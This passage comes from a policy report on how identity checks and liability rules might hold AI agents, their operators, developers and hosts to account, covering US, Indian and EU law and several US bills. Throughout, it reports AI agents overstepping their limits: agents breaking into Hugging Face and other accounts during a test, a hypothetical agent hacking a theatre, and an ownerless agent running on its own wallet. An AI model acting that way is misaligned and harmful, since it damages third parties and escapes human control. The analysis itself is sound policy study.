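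The rule's introduction calls for "rigorous" customer checks, but the conditions do not specify which documents a buyer must see or how to verify them. Much therefore depends on how closely officials read the descriptions. They should have time to do so, since the bureau expected only about 100 extra applications a year.

The November 2026 rule goes further because it covers data centres anywhere in the world. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and one that already had them must get a licence within 90 days or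 risk losing access to future exports. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. The background to the rule includes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that US authorities are investigating whether the firm diverted Nvidia chips to China.

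The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. The most powerful chips that qualify for the January policy score just under 21,000 each, so it would take more than 570 of them to cross the threshold. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across its own sites.

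Congress may give Commerce clearer authority over cloud access. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act has passed the House but is not yet law. Lawler told Congress that present controls apply to physical exports and not to access through the cloud. The November rule addresses this by regulating chips according to how their holder intends to use them. The bill would let Commerce regulate remote access directly, but would leave the department to decide whom hosts must identify.

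### Microsoft asks for a mandate

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on the government to require large US cloud hosts to screen customers who develop AI on their machines and to report suspicious behaviour. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) describes the proposal as part of an effort to limit harmful AI development by America's rivals. ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026) reports that Smith also wants the government to test advanced models before release and have the power to delay them.

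Smith has held this view since at least 2023, when Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* urged Congress to require AI developers to "know their customer, their cloud, and their content". The proposal resembles banks' know-your-customer rules, but a cloud host could find it considerably harder to judge whether a customer is developing AI, or behaving suspiciously, than to check an identity.

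Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It told the Senate Commerce Committee that it was spending more than $80 billion in one fiscal year on AI infrastructure. Smith presents customer checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models. According to The News International, these models create business for cloud hosts because they need somewhere to run. Microsoft has separately praised them for increasing competition and giving customers more control. If customer checks make politicians more comfortable with open-weight models, Microsoft could rent out more machines.

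A large host can also afford compliance more easily. Suppose a screening system costs $500,000 a year regardless of how many customers a host has. A host with a million customers pays 50 cents per customer, while a host with 5,000 pays $100, a third of the yearly rent for a $25-a-month server. Limiting the duty to large hosts would spare the small ones, but anyone who wanted to avoid screening would then know to use a small host.

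Neither point shows that the proposal is bad. Microsoft would have to screen its own customers, and a company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public. In 2021, commenters objected to the cost, the loss of foreign business and the ability of hackers to evade the checks, and these objections apply to Smith's version too. His version also requires hosts to judge behaviour, so it would intrude further on customers' privacy than an identity check.

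### India's five-year records

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, is a government agency that handles cyberattacks. On 28 April 2022 it issued directions to data centres, cloud hosts, companies that rent out virtual servers, and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN relays a customer's internet traffic through its own servers, so websites receive the VPN's address instead of the customer's.

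These businesses must keep the following for at least five years after a customer leaves:

- the customer's verified name, address and contact numbers
- who owns the customer, if it is an organisation
- the dates of the rental and the customer's stated purpose
- the internet addresses assigned to the customer
- the email address, internet address and time recorded when the customer signed up

Unlike the American proposal, CERT-In's directions cover both Indian and foreign customers. Separate provisions require organisations to report cyberattacks within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days. CERT-In delayed the identity checks until late September 2022 to give companies time to prepare.

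Several VPN companies chose to remove their servers from India rather than keep the records. ExpressVPN announced its decision in June 2022, Surfshark and NordVPN soon did the same, and Proton VPN followed in September. Most had promised customers not to record their activity. But ExpressVPN, Surfshark and Proton went on offering Indian internet addresses from servers in places such as Singapore, so a customer in Delhi could still appear to be in India while the company kept no records there. Around the end of 2024, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian app stores after the government intervened. This made the app stores gatekeepers too, though removing an app doesn't affect people who have already installed it.

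There seems to be no good study of whether the directions reduced crime. Reported losses from cyber fraud tripled between 2023 and 2024, to about 228 billion rupees, according to figures the Home Ministry gave parliament. That doesn't prove the directions failed, because much of this fraud is carried out through phones and bank accounts, and losses might have grown even faster without them. A better test would be how often a host's customer records led to an arrest, but CERT-In hasn't published those figures.

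The VPN companies' departure from India is also weak evidence about how cloud hosts would respond, since the large cloud companies stayed. A VPN company sells privacy and can serve India cheaply from abroad, whereas a cloud host can't easily move a large data center near Mumbai.

### Would any of these rules catch a harmful agent?

| Measure | Who has to check | Whom they check | Status in December 2026 |
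|---|---|---|---|
| US identity checks, proposed in 2024 | US cloud hosts and their resellers | Foreign customers of any size | Apparently never finalised |
| US training reports, proposed in 2024 | US cloud hosts and their resellers | Foreign customers training very large models | Underlying order revoked |
| US chip rule, January 2026 | Chinese buyers of certain chips, through the exporter | Remote users of those chips | In force |
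| US chip rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | Large customers with headquarters or parents in China and other embargoed countries | In force |
| Microsoft's proposal, December 2026 | Large US cloud hosts | Customers developing AI | Proposal only |
| CERT-In directions, April 2022 | Data centres, cloud hosts and VPNs in India | All customers | In force |

If the ticket agent's operator lives in Ohio and rents a $25 server from an American host, only a rule like India's would require the host to identify them. The 2024 proposal would have let the host stop checking once it was satisfied that the customer was American. A foreign operator could have tried to exploit this by signing up through a US shell company, and the host would have had to find the company's real owner without a federal register to consult.

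The chip rules don't help because agents need too little computing power. An operator could run a private open-weight model on a machine with eight chips, each just under the January limit. Together the chips would score about 168,000 units, or 1.4 per cent of the November threshold. The operator could run about 70 such machines before a data centre had to treat them as a significant customer, and then only if they had a nationality the rules cover.

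The 2024 proposal would have required hosts to identify foreign persons, but an agent that rents its own server, as Conway Cloud intended agents to do, is not a person and has no nationality. A host could have argued that it had nobody to identify. Commerce could have replied that the real customer was whoever funded the agent's wallet, but identifying that person would not help if they had died.

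The proposal covered only services on which customers can run software they choose, so it would probably also have missed most inference hosts, even though they can see more of what agents do. India's directions name cloud hosts and data centres, and it is unclear whether a company that only sells a model's outputs counts as either.

Login records may be the most useful information covered by these rules against agents that take over other people's accounts, as OpenAI's did. A dated list of the IP addresses used to access each account could show when a stranger took it over and where investigators should look next.

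### What a rule aimed at agents would need

A rule for agents would have to cover domestic customers, including those who spend little, because a harmful agent can run on the cheapest server. It would also have to cover inference hosts and companies that resell server rental or inference. Providers would then have to identify nearly everyone who rents a server or buys access to a model, including journalists and dissidents with good reasons to stay anonymous.

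Basing the check on what an account can do is one way to reduce the burden. A server that hosts a blog must answer visitors but rarely has to contact thousands of other machines. Many hosts already block new customers from sending email directly because of spam. A law could similarly let unidentified customers rent a restricted server and require identification before the host lifts the restrictions. This would hinder agents that scan the internet for targets. It would do less against the ticket agent, which might need to contact only one theatre and one inference host.

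The rule would also need to ensure that somebody remains responsible for the account. The rules in the table all focus on who the customer is, and none requires a regular check that a person is still in charge. A host could ask the named person to confirm every three months that they still want the server. This would stop the ownerless agent in the earlier example, which had $600 in its wallet, within about three months instead of a year. The confirmation would have to require something the agent doesn't control, such as a security key on the person's phone, since an agent with access to the operator's email could click a confirmation link itself.

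Some honest customers would forget the quarterly deadline. If 1 per cent of a host's 100,000 customers missed it, the host would have 1,000 accounts to deal with each quarter. It could block their outgoing connections first and delete nothing for several months. This would stop an ownerless agent without destroying a small company's records. Customers who run essential services could name a second contact.

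Hosts should keep records long enough for victims to trace an attack. Outside researchers took about four months to link the attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents, so the two-year retention period in the American proposal would probably have been enough. India's five-year period would help with slower investigations, but would also leave more personal data for thieves to steal. The exemption for hosts with good abuse prevention is worth keeping in a narrower form. A host that reliably catches attacks could skip some document checks, as long as it still recorded who used which IP address and when.

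Even a rule with all these features would do little against an operator who pays a stand-in to open the account and confirm it every quarter. It would mainly stop abandoned agents and make careless operators easier to find.

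## Host liability under current law, and the rival proposals

Even a good identity rule would sometimes identify only a penniless stand-in. The theatre's lawyers would then consider suing the host, which has an office, a bank account and probably insurance. Under the law as it stood in December 2026, they would struggle to win damages from the host in the United States but would have a better chance in some European countries. Most of the rival proposals would let the theatre sue the model's developer instead.

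### Suing a host in the United States

A cloud host's first defence would be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 statute that overrode the Prodigy decision. Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If an agent attacks someone in a blog post, as in the matplotlib case, the company hosting the blog is almost certainly protected, even if it ignored complaints.

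The protection may extend to a break-in, even though that is less like publishing. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a man's computer froze after another user sent him a malicious program. A federal appeals court ruled that the program counted as information from someone else, so he could not sue America Online for letting it through. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), however, another appeals court allowed a claim against a modelling website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find women to rape. The victim was suing over the site's failure to warn her, not over anything it had published. The theatre could similarly argue that its claim is about the host's failure to switch off a server.

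An inference host has a weaker claim to this protection, because courts may not treat a model's output as information from somebody else.

Section 230 only removes liability, so even if it didn't protect the host, the theatre would still need a legal claim. It could allege that the host aided and abetted the break-in, but *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) makes this difficult. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their services and had done too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the family because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had only offered the group the same service as everyone else. The family had not identified a duty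 for such companies to cut off customers who use the service illegally, though the Court accepted that one might exist in some situations.

The theatre's case would be stronger in one respect, because a host that had received the theatre's logs would know which customer was attacking whom, whereas Twitter had no known connection to the nightclub attack. But knowing about a wrong does not amount to taking part in it, and a court will rarely hold a host liable for inaction unless it had a duty to act.

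The theatre could also claim that the host was careless. American courts generally don't require a business to protect strangers from its customers unless it has a special relationship with either the stranger or the customer. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and most of the theatre's $100,000 is lost ticket sales. The host's terms of service no doubt forbid hacking, but the theatre is not a party to them.

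Realistically, the theatre can hope only for information from the host. It can sue the unknown operator as "John Doe" and ask the court to order the host to hand over the account records. If those contain only a wallet address, the case may end there.

### A host that ignored a warning

If the theatre loses $20,000 before it sends the host a log of the attack, and another $80,000 over the following week because the host does nothing, its claim for the $80,000 is clearly stronger because the host had been warned. But in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court sided with Cox, which had received a great many warnings.

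The internet provider Cox received more than 163,000 notices in roughly two years from a firm working for Sony about subscribers who were apparently pirating music, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Cox kept serving customers who had been reported repeatedly, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict because Cox had not intended the piracy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Copyright owners can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that a particular subscriber will infringe is not enough, and IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not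 Contributorily Liable* (2026) quotes the Court's view that liability cannot rest only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it".

The ruling concerns copyright, so it would bind a court in the theatre's case only if the agent had infringed copyright, for example by copying recordings of the theatre's shows. But a host would surely also cite it in a hacking case. An ordinary cloud host would easily pass both tests because it doesn't advertise to hackers and its servers have many lawful uses. MaxiDed, whose merchants listed the kinds of abuse each server allowed, would probably fail. Conway Cloud is a harder case. Renting to unidentified agents makes crime easier but doesn't invite it, and those agents can do lawful work.

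The music companies also lost on a second theory, under which a business is liable if it profits directly from infringement it could stop. The appeals court found that Cox did not profit directly, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A cloud host that charges a flat $25 a month could make the same argument. An inference host that charges per request earns more the longer an attack lasts, though it would earn as much from the same number of harmless requests.

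*Cox* also matters to anyone drafting a safe harbour for compute hosts. Copyright law offers internet providers a safe harbour if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. Cox lost the safe harbour because it had no such policy during the period in dispute, but the Court found it not liable anyway. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, warned that providers now have little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions. Compute hosts would have just as little reason to meet the conditions of their own safe harbour unless a statute first made them liable. The majority also remarked that when Congress wants one party to be liable for another's wrong, it usually says so expressly, which suggests that courts won't create host liability on their own.

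### The European exemption for hosts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host, including a cloud or web host, is not liable for what its customers store if it doesn't know about illegal activity or content and acts promptly once it does. A complaint establishes that knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A log showing thousands of guessed passwords might be enough, but a list of odd bookings might not. The Act doesn't set a deadline in hours, which matters because agents can take over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

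As with the American copyright safe harbour, a host that loses the exemption is not automatically liable. The theatre would still need a claim under national law. In France, careless conduct that causes a loss is generally enough, even if the loss is purely financial, so a theatre in Lyon might have a decent claim for the $80,000. A theatre in Berlin would find it harder, because ordinary negligence claims in Germany generally don't cover purely financial loss.

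EU countries may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or transmit, or to look for illegal activity. A law that made cloud hosts scan all customers' traffic for harmful agents would probably breach this ban. A court can still order a host to stop a particular customer. Hosts don't lose the exemption merely by looking for illegal activity voluntarily, which avoids the worst of the Prodigy problem. But anything they find can count as knowledge, so a nervous host may still prefer not to look.

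Inference hosts fit these rules poorly because the exemption covers information that customers supply, and a model's output comes at least partly from the host. If courts decide that selling outputs is not hosting, inference hosts will lose both the exemption and the protection from monitoring duties. Governments could then require more of the companies that can see an agent's plans than of those that only rent out the server it runs on.

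### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. Axios expects it to make compensation easier to obtain. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes either too difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

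The theatre could not claim under the directive, because only human beings can, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive doesn't cover property used solely for work, data used for work, or lost revenue on its own. A better example of a claimant is a family whose photographs disappear because of a defect in an AI agent they bought.

If the agent's manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, they can claim from a fulfilment service provider. If they can't identify any of these, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. This is a form of gatekeeper liability, because the distributor or marketplace can avoid paying if it can identify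 whom it deals with.

A pure compute host is almost certainly outside this chain. It does not make, import or sell the agent. It is not a fulfilment service provider either, because such a provider handles at least two of the storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch of goods, and renting out a server is none of these. The directive also covers some digital services that a product needs to work, such as the traffic data for a navigation system, but only where the manufacturer controls their inclusion. The manufacturer has no such control when the operator picks the server.

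By contrast, an inference host that sells its own model can be liable as a manufacturer, because the directive treats the developer of an AI system as one. The directive exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a volunteer who publishes an open-weight model may not be liable. But a company that builds the model into a product and sells it under its own name is liable as the product's manufacturer. This closes part of the gap for open-weight models, though not where an operator downloads the model and runs it on a rented server.

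### Bills against operators and developers

American legislators have focused on the companies that make and use agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly running agents that recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

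The existing statute is hard to apply to agents because prosecutors have to prove intent. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) explains that they must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not rely on the existing statute for such cases. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, replied that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly plead ignorance. The bill's "should have known" test would largely settle this in Kajunju's favour.

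The other main bill is Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Targeted News Service, which distributes congressional press releases, lists it as a discussion draft of 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and the theatre is one such third party. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The theatre would therefore not have to argue about what counts as careful AI development.

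Neither bill appears to cover a company merely because it hosts an agent, though OpenAI and Anthropic would be covered as developers. Both bills would help when the operator is missing, because the theatre could still sue the developer. But the theatre would have to find out which model the agent used, and hosts have most of that evidence. The cloud host might know which inference host the server contacted, and the inference host would know which model it ran. Suing developers over untraceable agents therefore depends on hosts keeping records, even if the hosts themselves never have to pay damages.

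Open-weight models are harder for both bills to handle. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't restore them on copies already downloaded. Under the Hawley–Murphy test, a court might decide that publishing a capable model is unreasonable whatever safeguards it has. That could come close to banning such models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban them. If courts were more lenient, the theatre could have no one to sue.

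An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, has two features that would suit hosts better. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a company that deploys an AI system could ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. This is close to residual liability. Applied to compute, it would let a host leave the case by producing an operator who could pay, which would give the host a reason to know its customers. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would also require foreign developers to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, and those names would be listed in a public register. That would help a victim begin a lawsuit but not collect money held abroad.

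### Strict liability for developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the most developed case for holding developers strictly liable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat building and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for resulting harm even if they had been careful.

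Ordinary liability stops working when a disaster is too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil also proposes punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and its model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 million, but the developer expects to pay only $5 million because it can't pay more than it owns. If the same flaw has a one-in-100 chance of causing a minor accident first, the court could add $4.5 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer would then expect to pay the missing $45 million.

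Weil's method requires a court to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The method also works only if the developer is wealthy. A small team that publishes an open-weight model would go bankrupt at the first large award, so the calculation would affect it as little as Shavell's models predict for any judgment-proof injurer.

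Neither Weil's approach nor a model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, covers pure hosts. That law would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm only on frontier developers, and it expressly excludes businesses that deploy models. The group's other model law, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), is broader. According to the institute's summary, developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable for a defective model, in shares that reflect their contribution to the harm. An inference host selling access to someone else's model could plausibly count as a distributor, but a company renting out a bare server probably could not.

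Under that second law, the developer of an altered model would stop being its manufacturer only if somebody had changed the model substantially and unforeseeably. People routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a developer could hardly call this unforeseeable. The developer would probably stay liable, but the victim could collect damages only if they could find the developer and it had money to pay.

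### Insurance, bonds and a fund for victims

A bond is a sum that an operator sets aside, or that a surety company promises to pay, before an activity begins. It can compensate a victim even if the operator disappears, as long as the victim can link the agent to the bond. The bond covers the machine or account regardless of which model runs on it, so on rented servers it also applies to agents that use open-weight models. An agent running on a home computer would escape the requirement unless other services also demanded proof of a bond.

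Hosts would have to enforce a bond requirement, because the operators who most need a bond are the least likely to buy one. A host would run an agent only with proof of a bond, and would switch it off when the bond expired. This would also stop an ownerless agent, unless the agent could renew the bond itself.

The difficulty with bonds is their cost. If a surety charged 2 per cent a year for a $100,000 bond, the operator would pay $2,000 a year, nearly seven times the rent of a $25-a-month server. Legislators could require bonds only for agents with risky permissions, such as the ability to spend large sums or contact thousands of machines. But an agent can exceed its permissions, and the agent that took a place in the fitness class was probably doing something its owner considered trivial.

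A cheaper arrangement could be modelled on motor insurance. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. Hosts could contribute to a similar fund. In the earlier example of a host with one million customers, 100 of them harmful, a fund that paid $100,000 for each harmful customer would need $10 million a year, or about 83 cents a month for each account.

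Such a fund would help the theatre more than any other proposal, because the theatre would have to show only that an untraceable agent had caused its loss. But the fund would do little to prevent such losses unless hosts whose customers caused more harm paid more into it. Even then, administrators would have to trace attacks to particular hosts and watch for businesses that falsely blamed agents for ordinary losses.

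### Registering agents

Arbel and colleagues start from the problem of telling agents apart. In their opening scenario, a family asks an AI to speed up their internet connection. Copies of several companies' models work on the task together. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the plan.

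The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with stable goals so that the right agent can be penalized. The algorithmic corporation is supposed to provide both. Each company would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. An AI manager could give other AIs limited permission to act. Because the company would own the money and computing power its AIs need, the manager would have a reason to exclude any AI likely to waste them or get the company sued. Companies that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear.

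Registration could work well for contracts, where a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate. It is less convincing for break-ins, because a thief's agent does not need the law to recognise its actions. Hosts or websites would therefore have to turn away uncertified agents. The scheme would then also cover agents built on open-weight models, since the certificate belongs to the company rather than the model. A registered company could still own almost nothing, like the shell companies sold by company-formation firms, so registration would have to require minimum assets or insurance.

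Senator Mark Warner has put a more modest version before Congress, a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. His AI AGENT Act would have the US standards agency, NIST, identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm lists liability for an agent's mistakes among the questions the bill leaves open. A registry would let the theatre admit only registered agents to its booking system, but would not stop an agent posing as a human customer.

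| Proposal | Does it reach hosts? | If the operator is missing | If the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Only as developers or operators | The developer may be liable if its safeguards were poor | Unclear, since users can remove safeguards |
| CLAIM Act | Only as developers | The developer is liable if the victim can identify the model | Works only against a developer that courts can reach |
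| Weil's strict liability | Only as developers | Same as the CLAIM Act | Weak against developers with few assets |
| Insurance or bonds | Only if hosts must check for cover | Works while the cover lasts | Works on rented machines, but not at home |
| Registered agents | Only if hosts must refuse unregistered ones | Works if the registered company has assets | Works wherever hosts or websites demand a certificate |

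### The Trump administration's case for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, shares this view. Republicans also argue that new rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House that month, which President Trump called "morally binding".

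One serious argument for this position is that developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability under Shavell's analysis. Courts can also adapt old principles to new technology without waiting for Congress. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that this flexibility is the "genius" of the common law. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence claims can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, much as they have in computer security.

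But Ohm does not think existing law is enough. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that, at the same hearing, Ohm proposed letting victims of agents' cyberattacks sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute, with strict liability for serious injury or death. Ohm also observed that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Stanciuc reports that Weil is concerned that an agent may do what the law would punish in a person while leaving nobody liable. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, had earlier told senators that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse and could leave victims without compensation.

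The administration's own policy also weakens the threat of lawsuits. The Fulcrum reports that the White House's framework for federal AI legislation would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and would have Congress avoid open-ended liability. Bessent's principle could still work against OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own test. That principle would not help the theatre if the ticket agent's operator had told the agent to break in and then vanished. The developer could argue that the operator misused its tool, the cloud host could cite *Taamneh* and *Cox*, and the operator, the only party clearly liable, could not be found.
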